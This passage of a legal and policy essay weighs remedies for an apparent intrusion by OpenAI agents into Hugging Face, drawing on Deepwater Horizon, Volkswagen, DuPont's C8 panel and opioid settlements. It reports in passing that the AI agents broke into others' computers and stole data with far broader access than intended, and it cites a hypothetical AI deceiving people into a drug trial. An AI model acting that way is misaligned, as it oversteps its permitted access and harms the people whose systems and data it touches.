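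| Remedy | Face value | Cost to the developer | Value to recipients | Cost the developer expects beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash equal to the harm | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Cash equal to *H*/*p* | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Credits with a face value of $40 million | $40 million | $12 million | $24 million | $6 million |
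| Credits that cost the developer $40 million | $133 million | $40 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| $20 million in cash, plus credits that cost $20 million | $87 million | $40 million | $60 million | $20 million |

Credits with a face value of $40 million look like the right penalty for a developer that causes $20 million of harm and has an even chance of paying nothing. But the credits cost the developer only $12 million, so it expects to lose $6 million. If a better sandbox would have cost $10 million and prevented the whole incident, the developer should have bought it. It would rather take the risk, because its expected loss is less than the price of the sandbox.

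The credits are worth $24 million to the victims, which is more than they lost. They could be happy with a settlement that gives the developer little reason to be careful next time, so their consent is poor evidence that the amount is high enough.

The credits need a face value of about $133 million to cost the developer $40 million. They would then be worth $80 million to recipients, four times the harm. There is no obvious reason to give all of that to the victims. In the last row of the table, the developer pays the victims their $20 million in cash and spends the remaining $20 million on credits, which are worth $40 million to other people exposed to the same danger.

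The required face value is the target cost divided by *c*, which the developer knows but everyone else has to guess. If *c* were really 0.6, credits costing $40 million would be worth only $40 million to recipients, and cash would do just as well. Traces may be very valuable to defenders, but copying them costs the developer little, so releasing them without paying anything would be a light penalty, although embarrassment and further lawsuits might make the real cost much higher. It makes more sense to require traces on top of a payment than to count them as a large part of it.

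*H*/*p* is also a target for the total the developer pays for the incident. If California collects penalties and Hugging Face collects damages, both count towards that total, as would the cost of any credits.

More worryingly, the multiplier gives developers more reason to stay silent about the harm they do, because it doubles what they would have to pay. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing such harm. This is especially troubling for frontier AI because society relies heavily on developers to identify the risks.

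The multiplier could depend on what the developer did after the incident. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that fails to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or to take reasonable measures to do so. This fits the *H*/*p* rule quite well, because a developer that reliably reports its own incidents is much less likely to escape liability. Its *p* is therefore closer to 1, and it should pay little more than the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully solve the problem, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate their risks before anyone gets hurt.

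### What do scholars propose for AI?

Most writing on AI liability is about when developers should pay and how much, in money, and remedies in kind are hardly mentioned. But some of the proposals would change how useful those remedies are.

Lemley and Casey want the law to focus less on blame and more on making the owners and designers of robots bear the costs that the robots impose, partly because a machine feels no shame and so penalties that rely on human psychology don't work on it. They are wary of disgorgement for accidents, since a self-driving car doesn't profit from hitting a pedestrian. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites several scholars who are keener on disgorgement and would make developers give up profits that they earned unjustly and at other people's expense.

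Lemley and Casey also think that a judge should order a company to achieve a specific result and give it time to test the new code, because rushed code is often bad. But the order has to be more precise than an instruction to obey the law, and they cite federal appeals courts that overturned injunctions for being that vague. The injunction that LASST wants is open to the same criticism. As a last resort, Lemley and Casey would let courts shut a system down, but only rarely, because doing so also destroys its benefits.

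The law professor Gabriel Weil is more concerned with disasters so large that no developer could pay full damages, whoever is at fault. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes making developers pay before such a disaster happens, through punitive damages in cases where a system did limited harm but could easily have done far more.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a drug trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

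Hugging Face could argue that it suffered a near miss of this kind, because the agents had far more access than they are known to have used. That argument would be hard to win under current law. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that courts are reluctant to approve punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times larger. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed.

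It is odd, though, to give $2 billion to 100 people because of a danger to everyone else. Deterrence doesn't depend on who gets the money, so a legislature that adopted Weil's plan could send the punitive part to a defence fund, or require the developer to provide some of it in kind, at the same cost to the developer.

Weil would combine this with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. The Hugging Face attack has increased support for that idea. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) calls the known data theft "fairly benign" but argues that the law should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, which courts have traditionally subjected to strict liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable,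 let victims bring class actions and give them six years to sue after discovering an injury.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which requires the plaintiff to show a lack of reasonable care, because of how bankruptcy affects a developer's incentives. A developer worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might survive a disaster after the cautious release by persuading a jury that it acted reasonably. This is a good objection to strict liability for enormous disasters, but a weak one for an intrusion on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI could easily afford to pay for.

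For now, plaintiffs will probably have to prove negligence. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

Even negligence law doesn't cover the kind of harm for which Hugging Face most needs it. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly breaks into a company's database and does no tangible damage, but forces the company to spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. Tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, currently offers no remedy for that. Ramakrishnan would have courts create one by borrowing from the federal anti-hacking law. Juries could also infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, so the plaintiff would have less to prove about what went wrong inside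 the developer.

Insurance could help when a developer goes bankrupt, but coverage for AI harms is shrinking. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, though not catastrophes. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Weil would require developers to carry insurance, and more of it as their models become more dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a regular return for bearing the risk.

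Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical of this approach. They also point out that California's new safety law, S.B. 53, relies little on financial pressure. The law requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, but it caps penalties at $1 million, one fortieth of what the developer in the example above ought to pay.

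Insurance and bonds provide cash, so they cannot replace records that only the developer holds. Compute credits, by contrast, are a promise of future service, so they may be worth very little if the developer goes bankrupt, just when the harm is largest.

### Does payment in kind buy goodwill too cheaply?

Companies often like to pay in kind, which is a reason to be suspicious of such remedies. A developer that spends $40 million to provide $133 million of computing credits will probably announce that it has given $133 million, and it may look more like a donor than a wrongdoer. Some recipients will build their work around its models and become paying customers when the credits run out.

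These benefits reduce the real cost of the remedy. If each dollar of credits brought back 10 cents in publicity and later sales, *c* in the example would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and the developer would have to supply $200 million at face value to bear the same $40 million cost. The true effect could be larger. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage from a lawsuit deters a company more than the money it loses. If that is right, a settlement that restores a developer's reputation removes the stronger deterrent.

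Supporters of payment in kind can reply that a remedy is no worse for being cheap to supply. If a developer can provide $80 million of value by spending $40 million, that is better for the recipients than $40 million in cash and no worse for deterrence. A court or regulator could set the amount by what the developer gives up, minus what it gets back, rather than mistakenly using the face value. It could also let recipients choose a smaller sum in cash. If most of them took the cash, that would be strong evidence that the credits were worth less than the developer had claimed.

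This reply works only if somebody can check the developer's costs, and goodwill is particularly hard to value. The reply is more convincing for traces, which are unlikely to earn the developer goodwill because they show its agents breaking into other people's computers.

OpenAI did not choose the remedy in this case, so there is less reason for the usual worry that a wrongdoer will offer whatever it already has on hand. The price still matters. If the $100 million was calculated at list price, then on the illustrative numbers above the remedy would cost OpenAI $30 million and be worth $60 million to the people who used it. With an even chance of escaping liability, $30 million is the right amount for an incident that did $15 million of harm.

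## What has environmental restoration achieved?

For more than forty years, American environmental law has made polluters repair what they damaged, so there is a long record of how in-kind remedies turn out. Polluters have paid for thousands of acres of new marsh and for one of the largest health studies ever done on a single chemical. But restored habitat usually provides fewer ecological benefits than the habitat it replaces, and some projects have little to do with the original harm. Volkswagen also used part of its settlement to start a business.

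### Public trustees

Fishermen can sue for income they lose to an oil spill, but no private person can sue over the harm to birds, marshes and open water. Two federal laws, the 1980 Superfund law on hazardous substances and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, let federal, state and tribal officials claim for that harm as trustees for the public. Apart from the cost of assessing the injury, the trustees must spend the money, called natural resource damages, on restoring or replacing what the polluter harmed, or on acquiring the equivalent.

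NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995), a guide from the federal ocean agency, divides a claim into three parts. Primary restoration returns the injured place to the condition it would have been in without the spill. Compensatory restoration makes up for what the public lost before the place recovered. The third part is the cost of the assessment. If oil kills a marsh, replanting it is primary restoration. Creating extra marsh nearby is compensatory, because the dead marsh fed no fish and sheltered no birds for several years. The polluter can pay the trustees to do this work or do it itself, to standards the trustees set.

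### Why not just pay the market value?

In 1986 the Department of the Interior issued a rule that polluters owed either the cost of restoring a damaged resource or the lost value of its use, whichever was less. Where a market price existed, trustees had to measure the lost value by that price. Ten states and three environmental groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior* (1989).

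The judges imagined a spill that wipes out a colony of fur seals. Under the rule, the polluter would owe about $15 per seal, the price of a pelt, even if restoring the colony cost far more. Congress had required trustees to spend all of the money on restoration, so it would have been strange to let them collect too little to finish the job. If they did, either the trustees would abandon projects halfway or taxpayers would pay the difference.

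Interior argued that restoration can be wasteful, like spending $8,000 to repair a car that was worth $5,000 before the crash. The judges replied that this reasoning assumes a seal colony is interchangeable with other goods and that its value can be measured accurately, and they concluded that Congress had rejected both assumptions. They still allowed Interior to use a different measure where restoration is infeasible or its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the value of the resource. The department did not issue revised rules until 1994, as the same court noted in *Kennecott Utah Copper Corporation v. United States Department of Interior*.

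### How much habitat does a polluter owe?

Trustees often use habitat equivalency analysis to calculate the amount of compensatory restoration. Its unit is the discounted service-acre-year, which NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* web page defines as the value of everything one acre of habitat provides in one year. Later years count for less because people would rather have a working marsh now than later.

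Let *J* be the number of injured acres and *r* the discount rate. Let *L*(*t*) be the share of normal service that each injured acre loses in year *t*, and *G*(*t*) the share of normal service that each new acre adds in that year. If an acre of service is worth the same in both places, the number of acres the polluter owes, *P*, is:

*P* = *J* × [sum of *L*(*t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*] ÷ [sum of *G*(*t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*]

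Suppose a spill halves the service of a 100-acre marsh for four years, from year 0 to year 3. The public loses the equivalent of 50 acres each year. At a 3% discount rate, the loss is 50 + 48.5 + 47.1 + 45.8 = 191.4 service-acre-years.

Suppose each restored acre provides 80% of normal service for 25 years, from year 5 to year 29, on land that provided none before. Each acre then yields 20 service-acre-years, or 12.38 after discounting. The polluter owes 191.4 ÷ 12.38, or about 15.5 acres. This is much less than 100 acres because the damaged marsh recovers after four years, while the restored marsh provides service for 25.

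The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Acres owed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.5 |
| Discount rate of 0% | 10.0 |
| Discount rate of 7% | 25.5 |
| New acres give 100% of normal service | 12.4 |
| New acres give 60% of normal service | 20.6 |
| New acres start working ten years later, in year 15 | 20.8 |

The last row shows that, under this method, the debt grows by 3% for every year of delay, so a polluter can't shrink it by stalling.

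The method also avoids putting a price on the marsh, because the trustees only need to know what 15.5 acres of new marsh would cost. But NOAA sets conditions for using the method. A single unit must capture the service that both places provide. In NOAA's example, the unit is the density of grass shrimp, which local experts take as a sign of a marsh's health. The new service must be similar to the old one in type, quality and value. The change must also be small enough that each unit stays worth about the same, since one more pound of salmon matters much more in a year when the harvest has failed. A court could try to size a developer's security obligation this way, but only if it found a unit that met these conditions.

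### Does restored habitat work?

The 80% recovery assumed in the example is not especially pessimistic. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos et al., 2012) pooled data on 621 wetlands worldwide. Even a century after restoration, measures of plant and animal life were on average 26% lower than in comparable natural wetlands, and measures of functions such as carbon storage were 23% lower. Large wetlands and those in warm climates recovered faster. These averages don't translate directly into the service levels trustees use, but trustees who assume full recovery will probably ask for too little. In the example, they would get 12.4 acres when the public needed 15.5.

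Whether restoration is worth doing depends partly on the alternative. *Enhancement of Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services by Ecological Restoration* (Rey Benayas et al., 2009) reviewed 89 projects and found that restored sites had 44% more biodiversity than degraded ones and provided 25% more ecosystem services. *Restoration and Repair of Earth's Damaged Ecosystems* (Jones et al., 2018) reviewed 400 studies and found that, on average, active restoration made recovery neither faster nor more complete than ending the damage and leaving nature alone.

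That comparison may understate the effect of restoration, because people tend to intervene where recovery looks least likely. Still, it suggests that much of the recovery comes from stopping the harm, and that a court should be sure the polluter has stopped before giving it much credit for planting.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people and releasing millions of barrels of oil over 87 days. In April 2016 a federal judge approved a consent decree between BP, the United States and the five Gulf states. The wider settlement came to $20.8 billion, including up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, according to the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council's *11th Annual Public Meeting* (2026). Ocean News' *Deepwater Horizon Trustees Settle with BP for Natural Resource Injuries* divides the $8.8 billion into $1 billion that BP had already committed,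 $7.1 billion in payments over about 15 years, and up to $700 million for damage not yet known. Bradshaw (2015), who studied such settlements, called this settlement the largest ever for natural resource damages.

The last part makes sense because a victim that settles early may later find that it lost more than it knew. Hugging Face had not finished its own investigation when it disclosed the intrusion.

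The council consists of the five states and four federal agencies. Below it are seven groups with their own budgets: one for each state, one for the open ocean and one for the whole region. An eighth holds the money for unknown damage. The groups choose projects that fit a plan the council adopted in 2016, ask the public for comments and report every year. During the early restoration programme, the trustees needed BP's agreement to each project, but under the decree BP pays every April until 2031 and has no say in how the trustees spend the money.

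Restoration has been slow. By the end of 2025 the Deepwater Horizon trustees had received $5.54 billion, including interest, and had spent $2.44 billion, according to the Trustee Council's accounts. About $1.4 billion of the spending went to wetlands and other coastal habitat, $333 million to recreation and $122 million to administration and planning.

In late 2025, Louisiana finished a project at Lake Borgne that created more than 2,700 acres of marsh. Florida reported a roughly twenty-fold increase in scallop density at three sites between 2016 and 2025, although most of the increase was in one bay and scallop numbers fluctuate naturally. The trustees mostly report what they have built rather than how far the Gulf has recovered. The Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council (2026) expected to publish its second full review of progress late in the year.

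The largest project failed. In 2023 the trustees approved $2.26 billion for a channel to carry mud from the Mississippi River into Louisiana's dying wetlands and build more than 20 square miles of land. The fresh water also threatened the shrimp and oysters that local people harvest. Jeff Landry, who became governor in 2024, opposed the project because of its cost and its effect on fisheries (Brook, *He really turned the tide*, 2025). Oyster growers sued, the state ordered work to stop and the Army Corps of Engineers suspended the permit. In July 2025 Louisiana abandoned the project, for which it had received $618.5 million (Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council, *Louisiana Moves to Terminate Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Project*, 2025). That is nearly a fifth of all the money the trustees had released for restoration by the end of the year.

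The decree limited the damage by requiring Louisiana to use the unspent money for other restoration in the state. Louisiana could not move it into its general budget, as states did with their tobacco settlements.

The trustees have interpreted restoration broadly. Alabama has devoted about 60% of its released funds to recreation, including a boardwalk and a planned kayak launch. The spill kept people away from beaches, so these projects have a real link to the harm, but the link weakens as the projects get more ambitious. Alabama used $58.5 million of early restoration money to help pay for a beachfront hotel and conference centre. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the trustees had not properly considered alternatives, and they approved the project again the following year.

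### BP's research programme

BP also paid for research, which is probably the closest precedent for what Delangue asked of OpenAI. On May 24, 2010, while oil was still pouring out of the well, BP committed $500 million over ten years to independent research on the spill, though no court had ordered it to. According to *From Disaster to Understanding* (Zimmermann, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), the program, called the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI), began when BP's chief scientist telephoned Rita Colwell, a former head of the National Science Foundation.

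Colwell chaired a board of scientists that chose which projects to fund. It received 1,120 proposals in six rounds, sent them to outside reviewers and made 109 awards. BP kept some influence through GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement*, which gave the company a veto over changes to the general research themes and a joint say in the wording of calls for proposals. An early version also required BP's consent before researchers could take other funding that would open their work to freedom-of-information requests, but BP later waived that clause.

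The board required researchers to deposit their data in a public archive within a year of collecting it or when they published, whichever came first. It set aside enough money to support the archive until 2030. By GoMRI's count, $413.1 million went directly to research, which produced 2,150 journal articles and helped train more than 1,200 graduate students.

Most of this praise comes from people who ran the programme, so it should carry somewhat less weight. They admit that they brought in public health experts too late and should have planned from the start for someone to pull the findings together. Still, the programme seems to have been independent and quick. BP distributed $45 million for urgent sampling in June 2010, before the board was fully organised, because evidence in the water would not last.

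The criminal cases over the Deepwater Horizon spill funded a separate $500 million research programme, which the National Academy of Sciences runs over 30 years. BP's plea agreement provided $350 million for work on preventing and responding to spills, according to the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. Transocean, which operated the rig, added $150 million. The same two pleas sent $2.544 billion to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation (NFWF), a nonprofit, for projects along the coast. BP's share was $2.394 billion, according to NFWF's *Plea Agreements*.

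### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. A consent decree that a federal judge approved in October 2016, together with related settlements, dealt with most of the cars and split the company's obligations into three parts:

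- Volkswagen would spend up to about $10 billion buying back or repairing the cars and compensating their owners. It would owe extra if it dealt with fewer than 85% of them, and it reached that target early.
- It would pay $2.7 billion into a trust for reducing nitrogen oxides, mostly by replacing old diesel trucks, buses and other engines. A later decree on larger cars raised this to about $2.9 billion. An independent trustee holds the money, and states and tribes choose the projects.
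- It would invest $2 billion over ten years in charging stations for electric cars and in promoting such cars, with $800 million of this in California.

The trust is closely tied to the harm because it pays to remove the same pollutant the cars emitted. The justification for the charging stations was looser. Volkswagen had sold its diesels as clean cars, so some customers might otherwise have bought a car that really was clean.

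Volkswagen made the $2 billion investment through a new subsidiary, Electrify America. Regulators approved its spending plans, and the chargers had to work with other manufacturers' cars. But Volkswagen owned the stations and could collect fees from drivers who used them. Existing charging companies such as ChargePoint objected that the government was forcing a large competitor into their market, with a budget that did not depend on earning a profit.

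In June 2022 the engineering company Siemens bought a minority stake in Electrify America in a deal that valued it at $2.45 billion, more than Volkswagen's entire ten-year commitment of $2 billion. A private valuation is not the same as cash, and charging networks were losing money at the time. But the valuation suggests that the commitment cost Volkswagen considerably less than $2 billion, so that *c*, the real cost of each dollar of the remedy in the earlier example, was well below 1.

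The obligation to spend $2 billion on chargers gave the public Electrify America, which became one of the largest fast-charging networks in the country, with about 1,000 stations. But an obligation to spend money on chargers does not by itself require anyone to keep them running. Rempel and colleagues (2022) tested 657 public fast-charging connectors from several networks around San Francisco and found that only 72.5% worked.

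### The C8 science panel

For decades DuPont used C8, also called PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and the chemical got into the drinking water of communities along the Ohio River. Residents sued in 2001. Their main difficulty was that nobody knew for certain which diseases C8 caused.

The 2004 settlement was designed to find out whether C8 was linked to disease. DuPont paid about $70 million in cash, installed filters for six water systems and agreed to fund a panel of three epidemiologists whom both sides had to accept. It would also pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring if the panel found a "probable link" between C8 and any disease, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not.

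The residents' lawyers spent the cash on a health survey instead of dividing it among tens of thousands of people. Between 2005 and 2006, about 69,000 residents were paid up to $400 each to answer questions about their health, and most also gave blood. On average, their blood contained several times as much C8 as that of other Americans. In 2011 and 2012, the panel announced probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high blood pressure during pregnancy, and high cholesterol. It found no probable link to many other conditions, including stroke and type 2 diabetes.

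Both sides had agreed in advance to accept the panel's findings. DuPont could no longer deny that C8 can cause the six conditions the panel had linked to it, and residents gave up claims over diseases the panel had not linked to C8. Each plaintiff still had to prove that C8 had caused their own illness. After DuPont lost several trials, the company and its former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,550 claims in 2017 for $670.7 million, an average of roughly $189,000 per claim before legal fees.

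The panel was a great scientific success, and its findings have informed the regulation of related chemicals in many countries. But residents waited about seven years for its answers, and some were ill the whole time. The medical monitoring programme was a disappointment. Chemours, which took on the obligation, reported years later that the programme had paid out less than $2 million of a possible $235 million. The headline figure had therefore overstated the programme's value by a factor of more than 100.

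### Projects in place of penalties

Most pollution cases are much smaller and end in a penalty paid to the government. Since the 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let some defendants reduce the penalty by carrying out a supplemental environmental project, which is environmentally useful work that no law requires of them. For example, a factory that released toxic gas might give the local fire department equipment for chemical emergencies.

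EPA's 2015 policy on supplemental environmental projects contains several rules that would suit a settlement with an AI developer. The project must have a nexus with the violation, meaning that it makes similar violations less likely, reduces the harm from the violation, or reduces a risk to which the violation contributed. A defendant normally gets at most 80 cents off its penalty for each dollar it spends on the project, and it must still pay a minimum penalty in cash. When it publicises the project, it must disclose that it undertook the project to settle an enforcement case, which makes it harder to present the project as charity.

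The Justice Department, which represents EPA in court, has repeatedly changed its mind about such projects and about payments to third parties in general:

- In June 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions barred most settlement payments to outside groups. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Sessions Ends Third Party Settlement Practice*, the previous administration had repeatedly made defendants pay community organisations that they had not harmed and that were not directly involved in the litigation.
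- In 2020 the department's environment division stopped using supplemental projects almost entirely, and the department put the ban on third-party payments into federal regulations.
- The division reversed itself in 2021, and in May 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland lifted the wider ban. Garland's memo defended supplemental projects as a remedy for the communities "most directly affected by violations", in the words of the Department of Justice.
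- On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew Garland's memo. The Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Third-Party Settlements* (2025) allows payments to non-governmental organisations that were "neither victims nor parties" only in limited circumstances.

In 2026, Raw Story's *Pam Bondi may have doomed Trump's slush fund*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the restrictions the Trump administration had restored could obstruct its own $1.8 billion fund for people who claim that the Justice Department mistreated them under President Biden.

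There are serious arguments for and against letting prosecutors direct millions of dollars from a defendant to a charity they favour. Doing so bypasses Congress's power to decide how the government spends money. But when the defendant pays a penalty instead, the money goes to the Treasury, and the people who live beside the factory get nothing.

If the Justice Department settled with OpenAI under the 2025 policy, OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was a victim. A payment of $100 million to independent security groups would need an exception. Work that OpenAI did itself might be easier to get approved, because it is not a payment to anyone, and this could push a settlement towards something like Electrify America. The policy does not bind California, Florida or private plaintiffs, who brought all four of the pending frontier AI suits described above.

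### What carries over to digital harm?

The reasoning in the *Ohio* case fits shared digital resources quite well. Public models on Hugging Face are free to download, so their market price is zero, like a wild bird's. If an intruder corrupted them, the cost of restoring them would be a much better measure of the loss than their market price. Primary restoration should also work better for software than for marshes. An engineer with a clean backup can restore a file exactly, whereas the average restored wetland still falls about a quarter below a natural one on the measures above.

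Stolen information is different because a company can't make a leaked dataset secret again, though it can replace a password. Even if OpenAI deletes every copy it knows about, nobody can be sure no others exist. There may be nothing to restore in such cases, and damages are the obvious remedy.

Compensatory restoration is harder to adapt. A marsh provides roughly the same service each year, so trustees can add up the years. The value of a cyber defence depends on what attackers do next, and they will try to get around it. Counting repaired vulnerabilities would therefore not show whether security had improved. It might still be possible to count something narrower, such as hours of lost service on a platform, and make the developer supply an equivalent amount.

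No one holds the internet's security in trust, either. The Superfund law covers resources that a government or tribe owns, manages, controls or holds in trust, which don't include Hugging Face's servers. A state attorney general can sue for the public but has no standing duty to assess the damage and spend the proceeds on repairing it. Congress or a state legislature could create a trustee with that duty, or the parties to a consent decree could set up a council like the one in the Gulf. BP's example suggests that the developer should not have a vote on the council.

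Speed also matters more after an AI incident than after an oil spill. The Gulf trustees can reasonably spend money for more than twenty years after a spill, because the coast will still be there. A plan to defend against the models of July 2026 could be out of date before its first annual report. BP's emergency sampling grants are therefore a better guide than the 15-year payment schedule, and a science panel for an AI incident would need to report within months.

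An expert panel like DuPont's may still be the most useful thing to borrow. DuPont had to pay for experts whom its opponents had also approved, and it had promised before they started not to contest their conclusions in court. OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents for six days, but it did so voluntarily, and neither it nor its opponents are obliged to accept the findings.

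## What have drug company settlements achieved?

The C8 panel produced knowledge that nobody could have bought. Drug companies have more often settled by handing over medicines they make and documents they already held, along with money that governments must spend on a stated purpose. The documents have exposed decades of deception and, in one case, a possible danger in a widely used drug. The medicines have probably saved lives, but they were worth far less than the headline figures.

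### Teva's naloxone

Teva, an Israeli company that makes generic drugs, completed a national US settlement in June 2023 over its marketing and distribution of opioid painkillers. Teva says it agreed to provide up to $4.25 billion over 13 years. Up to $1.2 billion of that was naloxone nasal spray, which reverses opioid overdoses. States could choose to take 20% of the spray's list price in cash instead. If every state had done so, Teva would have paid $240 million in place of the spray.

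The *Teva Global Opioid Settlement Agreement* (2023) offers 9.6 million two-dose kits over ten years. It prices each kit at $125, the "wholesale acquisition cost" (the manufacturer's published price before discounts). A state that takes cash instead gets $25 per kit, or 20% of that price.

Whether a state should take the cash depends on what it would pay for naloxone elsewhere, and that price has fallen considerably. Filter's *The Opioid Settlements Being Paid in Naloxone Don’t Quite Add Up* lists several prices that public bodies and charities have paid. CalMatters (2024) reported the lowest price for a nasal spray, which California negotiated with another manufacturer, Amneal.

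| What a state could buy instead | Price per kit | Kits for Teva's $25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brand-name Narcan spray, until 2021 | $75 | 0.33 |
| Brand-name Narcan spray, 2024 | $41 | 0.61 |
| Amneal's generic spray in California, from May 2024 | $24 | 1.04 |
| Generic naloxone for injection | Under $4.50 | More than 5 |

At 2021 prices, a state was clearly better off taking the kits than the cash. By 2024, a state that could buy kits at California's price did slightly better with the cash. All the kits Teva offered were worth about $230 million at that price, and only $394 million even at $41 a kit.

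Filter argued that governments offered a similar deal by Amneal should take the money, mainly because injectable naloxone is cheap. But many people are reluctant to use a needle, and Filter accepted that programmes should stock both injectable and needle-free naloxone.

Arizona, which chose naloxone spray over cash, receives 27,721 kits a year, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Opioids* web page. The cash would have been about $693,000 a year, enough for roughly 16,900 kits at $41 or 28,900 at $24. Kentucky also took naloxone, about 23,000 units a year, according to Louisville Public Media's *First shipment of naloxone doses delivered to Kentucky following Teva Pharmaceuticals settlement* (2024).

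Most states seem to have preferred cash, at least recently. BrownGreer's *Teva Settlement Dashboard* (2026) shows what each state is due, though not which option it chose. For every 1% share of the settlement, 28 of the 50 jurisdictions are due $2.53 million in the fourth year, while Arizona, Washington and four others are due $2.33 million. Nationally, the difference would come to $20 million a year, one twelfth of $240 million, so the larger group is probably collecting the cash.

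Some of the states that took naloxone already had a way to distribute it. Washington mailed its kits through an existing mail-order programme, which reaches remote areas and people who want privacy, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *Overdose reversal kits are available for free*. Rhode Island made its own deal with Teva. The settlements it announced in March 2022 included $28.5 million in cash, 1 million naloxone sprays and 67,000 bottles of the addiction medicine Suboxone, with the drugs to arrive over ten years (Insurance Journal, 2022).

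States can revise their choice every two years, which protects them if naloxone gets cheaper. States, not Teva, also decide who receives the kits. But a state that orders fewer kits than it forecast for the year loses the kits it did not order.

Arizona's attorney general says people have reported more than 500 lives saved with naloxone the office distributed. The state gave up about $1.4 million in cash for the first two years of Teva's kits, or less than $2,800 per reported rescue. That is very cheap even if many of those people would have survived anyway. But Arizona also buys naloxone with other settlement money, so some recipients would probably have had a kit without Teva.

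Statewide death rates can't show how much the kits helped. In Michigan, overdose deaths fell from 3,096 in 2021 to about 1,700 in 2025, and experts partly credited naloxone, according to CBS News. But deaths fell across the country, and states had many other sources of naloxone.

Later settlements let governments convert drugs into cash at similar rates. The law firm Skikos Crawford told an Oregon county that nine companies that settled in 2025 offered $844 million in cash and $355 million in drugs, and that governments could convert the drugs into at most $87 million in cash, or about 25 cents on the dollar. Amneal also offers up to 25% of its drugs' value in cash, but only in the last four years of a ten-year deal, according to *Amneal to Pay $88.5M in Settlement For Majority of Opioid Claims* (Roy, 2026).

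Governments have sometimes accepted drugs valued at list price, with no cash alternative. When Teva admitted to federal prosecutors that it had agreed with competitors not to bid for certain customers, it promised to donate two of the drugs involved, worth $50 million at wholesale acquisition cost, to humanitarian organisations. If Teva's own 20% rate applied to those drugs, the donation would be worth $10 million.

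### GlaxoSmithKline's trial register

On June 2, 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for hiding unfavourable studies of its antidepressant Paxil. According to the lawsuit, the company had run at least five studies in children and adolescents and released only one. GlaxoSmithKline called the charges unfounded but settled on August 26, paying $2.5 million and promising to keep an online register of its trial results for ten years.

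According to CMAJ (2004), the register had to cover trials from December 27, 2000 onwards, including their side effects and any changes made midway. The company had to publish the results of a new drug's trials within ten months of putting the drug on sale. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results* reported that the company also had to post summaries of past studies by the end of 2005, including older ones that would matter to a doctor's judgment.

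GlaxoSmithKline had announced the register before it settled. It published its paediatric Paxil results on June 10 and its plan for a register on June 18, according to American Medical News' *News in Brief* (2004). The lawsuit may well have prompted both steps, since Spitzer filed it only days earlier, but the public was already worried about antidepressants for children. A company spokeswoman told Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline Settles Paxil-Related Suit* that the settlement added a formal timetable. The court order also kept the company from quietly dropping the register once the attention had passed.

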